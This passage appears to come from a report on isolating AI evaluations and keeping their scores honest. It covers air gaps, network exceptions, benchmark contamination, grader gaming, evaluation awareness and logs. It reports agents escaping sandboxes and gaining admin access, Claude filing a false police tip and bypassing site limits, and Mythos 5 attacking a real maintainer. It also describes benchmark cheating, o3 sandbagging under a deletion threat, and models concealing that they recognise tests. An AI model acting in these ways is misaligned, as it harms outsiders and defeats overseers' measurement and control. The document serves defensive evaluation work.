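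In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed three kinds of weakness that the company's own agents had found in its new barriers: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had restarted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and internal use of its most advanced models. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses, but a boundary redesigned after a serious incident still had them, which makes the specialists' preference for physical separation easier to understand.

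### Access by choice: Anthropic's live websites

Testers sometimes give a model internet access because the task requires it. The UK AI Security Institute had done so before Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of its tests in July. Anthropic also allowed live web access in some of its own evaluations and internal work, and on 9 October it published an account of what Claude did with that access.

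Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

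IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message about a homicide that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the model had seen nobody. Sending a false tip takes no hacking skill. Reading a police website and submitting a form on it use the same connection, so a network rule that allows reading may well allow submitting too. If it does, the boundary depends on the model's judgement about which pages are only for reading.

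Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the risk from the tests, but some of the cases came from Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where people may need the web for their work.

### Why exceptions accumulate

OpenAI's package service was a sensible arrangement. Programmers usually rely on existing packages, so a model that can't install common ones may do badly for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Fetching packages through one internal service also looked safer than letting every sandbox contact the public package registries. OpenAI said the arrangement had balanced security and utility, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

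Most exceptions have a similarly good reason behind them:

- **Updates.** Operating systems and supporting services need regular repairs, and the easiest way to get them is over a network. Doing without updates is risky too. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine at OpenAI by using a recently published flaw in its operating system.
- **Authentication.** A service has to know who is using it, so machines may contact a central identity system or hold a shared password. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credentials for the package service, and agents managed to turn those into administrator access.
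- **Metrics.** Researchers who are paying for a long run want to see from their desks whether it is still working. The machine therefore sends out figures on its speed, errors and memory use.
- **Staff workarounds.** An engineer who needs one missing file may open a temporary connection and forget to close it. This is the habit that Babcock and colleagues warned about.

Safety measures can also add connections. Anthropic now asks its partners to monitor tests as they run and to alert a person if a model goes out of bounds, and OpenAI's monitors can page staff at any hour. An alert has to leave the test environment. A one-way link can carry it out, but stopping a run remotely also requires a connection back in.

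People usually add these connections one at a time, and each may look harmless when somebody approves it. OpenAI observed that security gaps often arise from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The risk adds up in a simple way. If each of n exceptions has a probability q of offering a usable way out during a year, and the exceptions are independent, the chance that at least one does is

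1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 5%, an invented figure. One exception gives a 5% risk, five give about 23%, and ten about 40%. The true risk could be higher, because the formula treats each exception separately, whereas OpenAI's agents combined weaknesses in several systems. A review that approves each connection separately can miss this combined risk.

Behind an air gap, staff have to meet all these needs by hand. This is slower, but each transfer gives a person a chance to ask what is crossing the gap and why.

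### What a true air gap would have changed

An air gap would have prevented all the break-ins at outside organisations described above. It would also have prevented the unintended actions on live websites during tests, but the testers could not have used live websites at all. Even a machine with no connections gives off heat, sound and radio noise, which could in principle carry information, though through a much narrower channel than an internet connection.

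The benefit to the test results themselves would have been more mixed.

| Case | Outside harm that an air gap would have prevented | Questions that it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | All four incidents | Could the model reach its intended target, and was the task solvable? |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The intrusion at Hugging Face and the use of accounts on other services | Did the agents work separately, and had earlier runs left anything behind? |
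| Anthropic and live websites | Actions during tests, but not during ordinary internal use | Does a task designed for the live web measure the same thing without it? |

In OpenAI's case, an air gap would have helped protect the scores as well as prevent harm to others, because it would have kept the agents away from online shortcuts. After reaching the internet, some agents read public material about ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that most already had the correct flag through cheating. The company's scorer checked only the flag, not whether the agent had found it by the intended method.

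An air gap would not have removed the message board. An air-gapped laboratory still needs software packages, and the obvious solution is to carry in a copy and put it on a shared service inside the gap. Agents that can write to that service can use it to leave notes for one another. Their scores would then reflect an unknown amount of help from other agents, even though nothing had left the laboratory.

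Material left over from earlier runs would also have been a problem. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and OpenAI reported that they used these to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had obtained the keys over the internet, but agents had also gained administrator access in June by exploiting the package service itself. This suggests that a shared service inside an air gap could carry a compromise from one test to the next.

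On 9 July, agents had replaced a trusted component of another cybersecurity test with their own version in the service's store. The replacement came from an outside account, so an air gap would have blocked this attempt. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had used the altered component. If one had, its result could have been wrong even though its own sandbox worked properly, and someone checking only that sandbox's network connections would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

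The quality of the tasks also affected how hard the agents tried to get past the test boundary. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect agent could score only 78%, and a reader who assumed the maximum was 100% would underestimate it. Similarly, in two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude searched elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. An air gap would have kept those searches inside the test environment, but it would not have fixed the tasks. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a test that each challenge can be solved.

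## Keeping test data and scores intact

A test score is trustworthy only if five conditions hold, including that every task has a solution and that the model has no access to the answers. An air gap cannot fully guarantee any of the five, because each can fail inside the isolated machine or before the test begins. It helps most with keeping answers from the model, since a disconnected model cannot look them up online.

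| What must hold | How it can fail behind an air gap |
|---|---|
| The tasks are the ones the testers approved | Someone carries in an old or damaged copy, or an earlier run changes a shared one |
| The model has not seen the answers | It met them in training, or the testers left them among the files it works with |
| The model cannot influence the scorer | The scoring code, or some output it relies on, sits where the agent can change it |
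| A correct solution exists and earns a pass | The checks require something that the instructions leave out |
| The testers know which model, software and settings produced the score | One of them changes between runs and nobody records it |

### SWE-bench Verified

An air gap can't keep out test answers that are already in a model's weights. The best-documented case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. AI developers long used the set to compare coding ability. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers repaired it, and its repair must pass tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

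OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, because many developers train on the public code the benchmark draws from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

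GPT-5 had access to the solution while it generated the questions, so they could have contained hints. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The exercise is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI's other reason is that many of the tests reject correct repairs. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

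That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Exposure to test problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass, because they knew details that the tests required and the description omitted. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers more of the problems. An air gap would not have prevented either error. Three engineers had independently checked every problem in 2024, before release, but they did not catch the faults.

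### Answers and scorers inside the test environment

Testers can also accidentally give the model the answers. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old test logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide what it found into solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without fulfilling the task's purpose.

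Some of the contamination came over the internet, and an air gap would have prevented it. GPT-5 and o3, for instance, found published solutions to exercises in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for benchmark answers too. But CAISI also reported that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that came with the task, which an air gap would not have prevented.

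This kind of mistake is common. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models from the company Poolside, says that all four agent benchmarks in its evaluation allowed some form of cheating. In some, the task files included the project's saved history, which contained the later fix. In others, the model could find a solution by searching the web. Poolside removed the leaked history before scoring its models and sent the corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers.

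Successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's logs, at 0.1% to 4.8% depending on the benchmark and type of cheating, although these figures are lower bounds. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examined how much cheating a benchmark would allow. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code and then build a way to score highly without doing the work, using only what a model could see and do during a real test. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, it reached a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. It identified 219 flaws, including answers within the agent's reach and scorers that shared an environment with the agent.

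These results are compatible. BenchJack's agent was told to cheat and could study the scorer first, so its scores show the worst case. CAISI's figures show how often a group of mostly 2025 models cheated without being told to, and newer models may cheat more often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which counts attempts whether or not they worked.

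Cheating does the most damage on the tasks that carry the most information. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR didn't regard any of these estimates as robust, but judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

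### Keeping answers and scorer out of reach

Some protections are simple. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, and none of them gained anything, because the scorer restored the original files before marking. For the payroll test, a fuller procedure would go like this:

1. The testers put a known correct repair of each program through the scorer and confirm that it passes. They also confirm that the faulty original fails. A second correct repair, by someone who hasn't seen the first, can reveal checks that are too narrow.
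2. They compute a hash of every task file, answer key and scoring script, sign the list and store it on another machine.
3. They keep the answers and the scorer on a separate system, which can itself be air-gapped. They strip the agent's copy of anything that gives an answer away, such as the later history of a project.
4. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness freezes its repaired program and shuts down the agent's environment.
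5. A fresh environment with clean copies of the checks scores the frozen program. The scorer has to run the agent's program to test it, so the process that records the mark should sit outside that environment and should not rely on the program's own report of success.
6. The testers compute the hashes again and compare them with the signed list. Matching hashes don't show what happened in between, which is another reason for the scorer to use its own copies.
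7. Someone else scores the frozen programs again on a different machine.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tried much of this on a large scale. It gives agents between 4 and 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. An isolated offline verifier then scores the frozen submission with its own clean checking code. Fourteen models made 2,912 attempts, and 38 (1.3%) included some effort to cheat. One model altered a tool in its workspace to hide changes it was not allowed to make, and another tried to guess the hidden seeds behind the test cases. Neither gained anything, and no tampering with the grader raised a score.

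Eight attempts did earn points by exploiting a weakness in the task itself, such as submitting stored copies of the public examples. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which changed no model's rank. The separation protected the scorer very well but was less effective against flaws in the tasks. Before the benchmark's release, they had also told agents to pursue a high score without doing the work, and in some trials the agents had the verifier's source code. This was a sensible precaution, because a scorer should remain secure even when agents can read its code.

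In one of the tasks, the agent has to train a small language model to solve chess puzzles, but it never holds the trained model. It sends training data to a separate service, which trains the model and stores each version privately. When the agent picks a version, the service seals it with file hashes tied to that attempt. After the agent's environment has shut down, the verifier checks the seal and tests the model on 1,000 private puzzles. The agent cannot substitute another model or grader, and the scoring runs none of the agent's code.

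Hidden test cases are useful even when nobody cheats. Cole and colleagues also scored the same submissions on the cases the agents could see, and the scores were 18 points higher on average. Gemini 4 Argon, whose solutions fitted the visible cases especially closely, would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on those scores.

Testers can repair an existing benchmark too. Wang and colleagues took four benchmarks whose basic design was sound and alternated between attacking them with BenchJack and fixing the flaws it found. The share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of the benchmarks it fell to zero within three rounds. Because the researchers used BenchJack both to find the flaws and to check the repairs, a different attacker might still find ways to cheat that it missed.

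Somebody still has to read the logs to see how a model got its score. Asking the model instead is unreliable, because models that AISI asked about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and automated monitors can reduce that work. METR (2025) released 10,919 transcripts for testing such monitors, including 103 in which models had tried, unprompted, to get round the limits of a task. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones.

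At that error rate, most alarms are false when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 85 of them. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 runs without cheating, so only about 15% of its 580 alarms are real. People have to sort the real alarms from the false ones, and the 15 cases the monitor missed remain in the results.

### Repeating a result

A score applies to a particular model with particular software and settings, and small differences in any of them can affect it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned that other evaluators ran it without only from their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it made major changes to its test software in February 2026, and that it uses only the 484 problems it could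 validate on its machines. Even the stated time limit can affect a score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four for the aircraft task, its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four.

If the testers record all of this, other people can try to repeat the result. Scoring is the easier part to repeat because the program is frozen, so a second machine should normally give it exactly the same marks. The main exceptions are tests that measure speed or memory use, which vary a little from run to run.

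Repeating the model's behaviour is harder. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, partly at random, and a fixed seed makes the random choices repeat. But most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where a seed isn't enough. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each step, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format,

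(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

In the first calculation, the computer rounds away the 1. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The order in which it combines their results can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests it is handling at once.

The resulting differences are usually tiny and harmless. Occasionally, though, two words are almost equally likely, and a tiny difference changes which one the model picks. Everything after that word can then change, so an agent that works for hours may produce different programs in two runs that began identically.

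Testers who control the machine can remove most of this variation. They can keep the same chip and software, process the same number of requests at a time, and turn on the deterministic settings in common AI software, which usually slow the model somewhat. The model can then often produce identical text every time on that machine. Isolation helps a little because no outside users share the chip. However, switching to a different generation of GPU may bring the differences back. Testers who use a model through its developer's API control hardly any of these conditions.

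For most tests, then, the realistic aim is to repeat the score approximately. Suppose the payroll model has a 93% chance of repairing each program, independently of the others. In a new run of 100 programs, it would still fall below the threshold of 90 about 9% of the time by chance alone. Several runs give a much more reliable result than one, provided the testers report all of them. Cole and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task, and counting only the best attempts would have added between 13.7 and 18.3 points to the scores of the seven strongest models.

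### The TrojAI test server

A US government research programme called TrojAI put many of these protections into practice on one server. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019. It aimed to find trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Research teams wrote trojan detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had never seen. The answer key was the list of models that contained trojans.

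*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test worked. A team packaged its detector in a container and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's server accepted no incoming connections, so it checked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It downloaded the container and copied it into a virtual machine with its own GPU. While the detector ran on the hidden models, the server switched off the internet link and blocked all outgoing connections from the virtual machine. Afterwards, the host machine copied the results out, computed the scores and updated a public leaderboard.

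NIST did not send the test models to the teams because, as Reese and colleagues explain, people could then have solved problems by hand, when the programme wanted automatic detectors. The teams could also have learned about the trojans by studying the models. Withholding the models made the work much harder for the teams and required a lot of extra software engineering, since research code often relies on its author being there to fix it. NIST therefore provided separate machines where teams could try out their containers on a small sample of public data.

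The server went online between runs and took its submissions from a commercial file-sharing service, so it relied on logical isolation rather than an air gap. NIST protected the scores mainly by keeping the answers to itself and doing the marking with its own software. The scores would have been less safe on an air-gapped machine with the answer key in the detector's folder.

Each score still gave a team a little information about the hidden data. A team could submit many versions and keep whichever happened to do best. NIST limited how often teams could submit. It also ran each official entry on the public training models to identify detectors that did much better on those models than on the hidden ones.

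### Whether outsiders can check a secret test

A serious drawback of hiding test data is that outsiders can't look for mistakes in it, so faults might last for years. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and anyone else could have done the same. When users discovered that the project history gave some answers away, the benchmark's public logs let them work out how much this had affected the leaderboard.

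But testers don't have to hide everything. NIST published the code of its TrojAI test harness and the training models for each round, and kept back only the models it used for scoring. Anyone could inspect how the scoring worked and what kind of problem the detectors faced. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* similarly recommends that evaluators share transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest. If they can't do that, it suggests publishing the test settings and explaining how reviewers looked for cheating. Testers can also publish old tasks once they have replaced them.

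A hash can help with one particular worry, that the testers might quietly change a secret test after seeing the results. Before the test, they publish

d = H(r, x),

where x is the complete test set, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. The random number stops anyone from working out a short answer by trying every possibility. When the testers eventually release x and r, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the test set is the one they started with. As with any hash, a match is no evidence that the test was any good.

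To check a secret test set for faults, an independent reviewer must read the tasks under a promise of confidentiality, and everyone else has to trust that reviewer's judgement. The work is also slow. OpenAI needed at least six experienced engineers on each of 138 problems to find faults that three earlier reviewers had missed, so a quick inspection of a secret test set would probably miss most such faults too.

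## How isolation changes what a test measures

A test with intact tasks, answers and scores can still mislead if the model will later work under different conditions. In use, the payroll agent could look up documentation, install a missing package and query the live database, but it can do none of these behind an air gap. If it repairs only 70 of the 100 programs in the isolated test, the company can't tell whether the agent is bad at repairs or just lacked documentation.

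How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a company underestimates a payroll agent, it loses some convenience, but a developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability may release it with too few safeguards.

Isolation can also change how a model behaves. Disconnecting a machine may make a task impossible by removing a file the task needs. AISI's *Incident Report* says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

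### Why testers left the internet on

AISI's report covers the July 2026 test in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI allowed open internet access in that test to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and to let agents download the tools they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

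The need for tools is a fairly weak reason not to isolate a model, because testers can supply many tools in advance, though they may not predict everything an inventive agent will want. The comparison with a human attacker is more persuasive, because attackers look things up as they go, and a model that can't do so may seem much less dangerous than it is.

Even with internet access, AISI's test could not fully reproduce a real attack. A real attacker can also deceive strangers and break into their computers, and no responsible test can let a model do that. AISI was trying to measure an attacker who used the public web only for research and tools, and a disconnected copy of the web could supply much of what that attacker would use.

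AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is building finer network controls into its practice networks to keep them as realistic as it can.

### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced a stored version of the web, the largest public attempt at a compromise. Constantin reports that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an in-house model got online through a badly configured server during a training run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. It now believes that such training should run offline until better safeguards exist.

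According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, OpenAI saves and indexes many web pages, which agents can search and browse much as they would online. Agents can also run code and operate a computer. Each task's permissions determine which tools, files and services an agent may use, and agents meant to cooperate can share particular resources. Constantin notes that some outside links remain because staff need them to run and watch the work.

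A saved web page doesn't include changes made after it was saved. OpenAI warns users of ChatGPT's offline search, a separate product, that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version. The research copy probably has similar gaps. An agent that fails to find a fact there may have searched badly, or the page may not be in the collection.

Saved pages also react poorly. On the live web, a shop runs out of stock, an account locks after too many wrong passwords, and a stranger may reply to a message or report it. Researchers can restore some of this behaviour. *Weblica*, by Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, describes an Apple system that records and replays web traffic, so pages look the same each time but still respond to the user. The system also adds artificial sites that a language model builds from real ones. However, a recording can't contain the response to a request that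 nobody made during recording.

For some tests, the lack of real consequences is an advantage. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to a police department, officers had to deal with it. In an offline copy, the form would have reached no one, and the testers could still have recorded that the model filled it in. They would not have learned how the police would respond.

### Models that recognise a test

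An artificial setting causes a further problem if it lets the model detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien explains how this ability can spoil two kinds of test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. In a test of how it tends to behave, it may act more cooperatively than it would in use.

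O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The note gave o3 a reason to fail, so the result shows that a model can act on what it believes about a test, but it is not evidence that o3 could recognise a test unaided.

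In AISI's tests, which O'Brien cites from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model to mention when it recognizes a test will probably miss most cases.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can weaken a good result. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that otherwise it breaks a rule with probability b. If it recognises a share s of the test runs, testers will observe a rate of

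r = (1 − s)b.

A model that breaks the rule in 5% of real jobs will break it in only 1% of test runs if it recognises 80% of those runs as tests and follows the rule in them. When none of n independent runs shows a behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 runs. If the model recognised 240 of the 300 as tests, only the other 60 count, and the limit rises to 5%.

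### What a sandboxed agent can find out

In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The researchers put it in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections, leaving only internal services that passed requests to language models.

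OpenClaw identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the employee running it. It also worked out which cloud company's hardware it was on and how AISI routed its requests. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand models AISI had adapted for its research, and the agent used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's work. After each round, the researchers removed or hid some of the clues, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. The agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

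The researchers had told OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents investigate on their own. It also didn't measure whether the discovery changed the agent's behaviour on any other task. But many of the clues were in settings and services inside the boundary, so an air gap would not have removed them.

AISI points out that an empty environment can itself suggest a test, so removing every clue that an AI is being tested may not work. A real office computer has old documents, half-finished work and messages from colleagues, while a newly built test machine may have one folder and a set of instructions. Testers can add imitation files and messages, but these have to be convincing.

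### Replaying an attack

If a model behaves badly because it thinks nothing around it is real, a simulated test could make it look more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During the July test, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character.

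The researchers returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the response to every action, so nothing reached the internet.

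Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it had without them. But when the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Testers who want a model to leave real people alone should evidently tell it directly, but they can't rely on that instruction alone.

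Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, though the researchers think this may partly be because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

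The replay is good evidence that a mistaken belief about the target doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act in a real network, because the replay was itself a simulation and the model may have doubted the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected simulation too often.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the dates around it were in 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model appeared to believe it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal work, although the tasks were real. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

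### A hundred simulated scenarios

The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July behaviour was a one-off, and ran eight models through them several times. Each exercise had a permitted target, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
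|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the score probably means something different for each model. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, and it might go further where attacking was easier. Isolation can create the same problem. If the boundary makes a harmful action impossible, a model that would have taken it can get the same score as one that would have refused. Testers can better distinguish the two by giving the model an imitation target that it could attack and by reading its reasons for stopping.

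The newer models' suspicions also make their scores hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than its rate in a real exercise. The newer Claude models' rates may instead be lower than in a real exercise, because these models often suspected a test of their conduct, which could have made them behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

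Anthropic attributes a decline in biased reasoning across its models to changes in training, and reports some evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently distinguish better conduct from better recognition of the test. Both may have contributed to the decline, but AISI's results don't show how much each did. They also don't show how much of the models' suspicion came from isolation itself, since a connected test can look artificial too.

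### Whether replicas are good enough

People who think isolated tests are unrepresentative can cite Anthropic's experience before July. Anthropic says its checks before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. The problem emerged only on a real network used by strangers. AISI has similar doubts about some of its simulated tests, which examine whether models would sabotage safety research. Good results in these tests do not show that models will never do so in real conditions, because the models may recognise the tests and AISI can try only a limited number of scenarios.

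The 100 scenarios are strong evidence against this. Once AISI knew what to look for, it reproduced the behaviour in simulation, and Mythos 5 attempted the attack in most runs. The earlier tests had therefore missed the problem because they lacked the right situation, a hard task with a tempting route through somebody outside the exercise, and not because they were isolated. Anthropic has since added such a situation to its pre-release checks, a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution.

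Replicas seem good enough for most questions testers already know to ask. They are worse at revealing problems nobody has thought of, because their designers decide which people, websites and opportunities they contain. Live use doesn't have this limit, but a member of the public may be hurt before testers discover a problem.

Some results from replicas are also stronger evidence than others. If an isolated model breaks into a practice network, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may have lacked a tool, deliberately underperformed or been unable to do it. Similarly, a serious violation in a replica is stronger grounds for concern than good behaviour there is for reassurance.

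| Claim | What an isolated test can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task with these tools | Direct evidence, if it succeeds honestly | Little, if the tools will be the same in use |
| The model could not do the task even with internet access | Weak evidence, because it lacked that help | A good offline copy and strong efforts to draw out its ability, then perhaps controlled access |
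| The model sometimes breaks a particular rule | Strong evidence, if it does so in the test | Tests in other settings, to estimate how often |
| The model will respect limits on live systems | Some evidence, if it had a realistic chance to break them | Supervised work on live systems |
| The model copes with changing websites and unpredictable people | Limited evidence from imitations | Supervised use with people who have agreed to take part |

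### Supervised exposure in stages

Checking the last two claims requires some contact with the real world, which testers can increase gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a sequence. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, monitors them closely when its own staff start using them, and adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment when it releases them to the public.

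The payroll company could do something similar on a smaller scale, starting with an isolated copy of its payroll system containing invented employees. If the agent did well, the company might then let it read the live system while engineers reviewed and installed every repair. Later the agent could install repairs itself for one small office, watched by somebody who could stop it and restore the old version. Adding one permission at a time makes it easier to see what caused a change in the agent's behaviour.

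Supervision doesn't remove evaluation awareness, since an agent may notice that an engineer is checking everything it does. Nor does supervision make a weak boundary safe. AISI (2026) wrote after its replay study that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected. Live tests should therefore reach only systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and testers should be able to undo any change.

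Tests of hacking ability may never reach the final stage, access to the open internet, because nobody can get consent from every stranger an agent might contact there. A developer will therefore have to decide on release without having seen how the model acts with that access.

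## Keeping logs and monitoring trustworthy

Reviewers can rely on a log if it is complete, each entry was accurate when the harness wrote it, and nobody has altered it since. Somebody also has to read it in time to act on it. An air gap guarantees none of these four conditions and can delay the reading.

### How logs fail behind an air gap

A log can lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per model reply. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Refused replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Those logs contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. An air gap would not have prevented this, because the harness itself dropped the entries.

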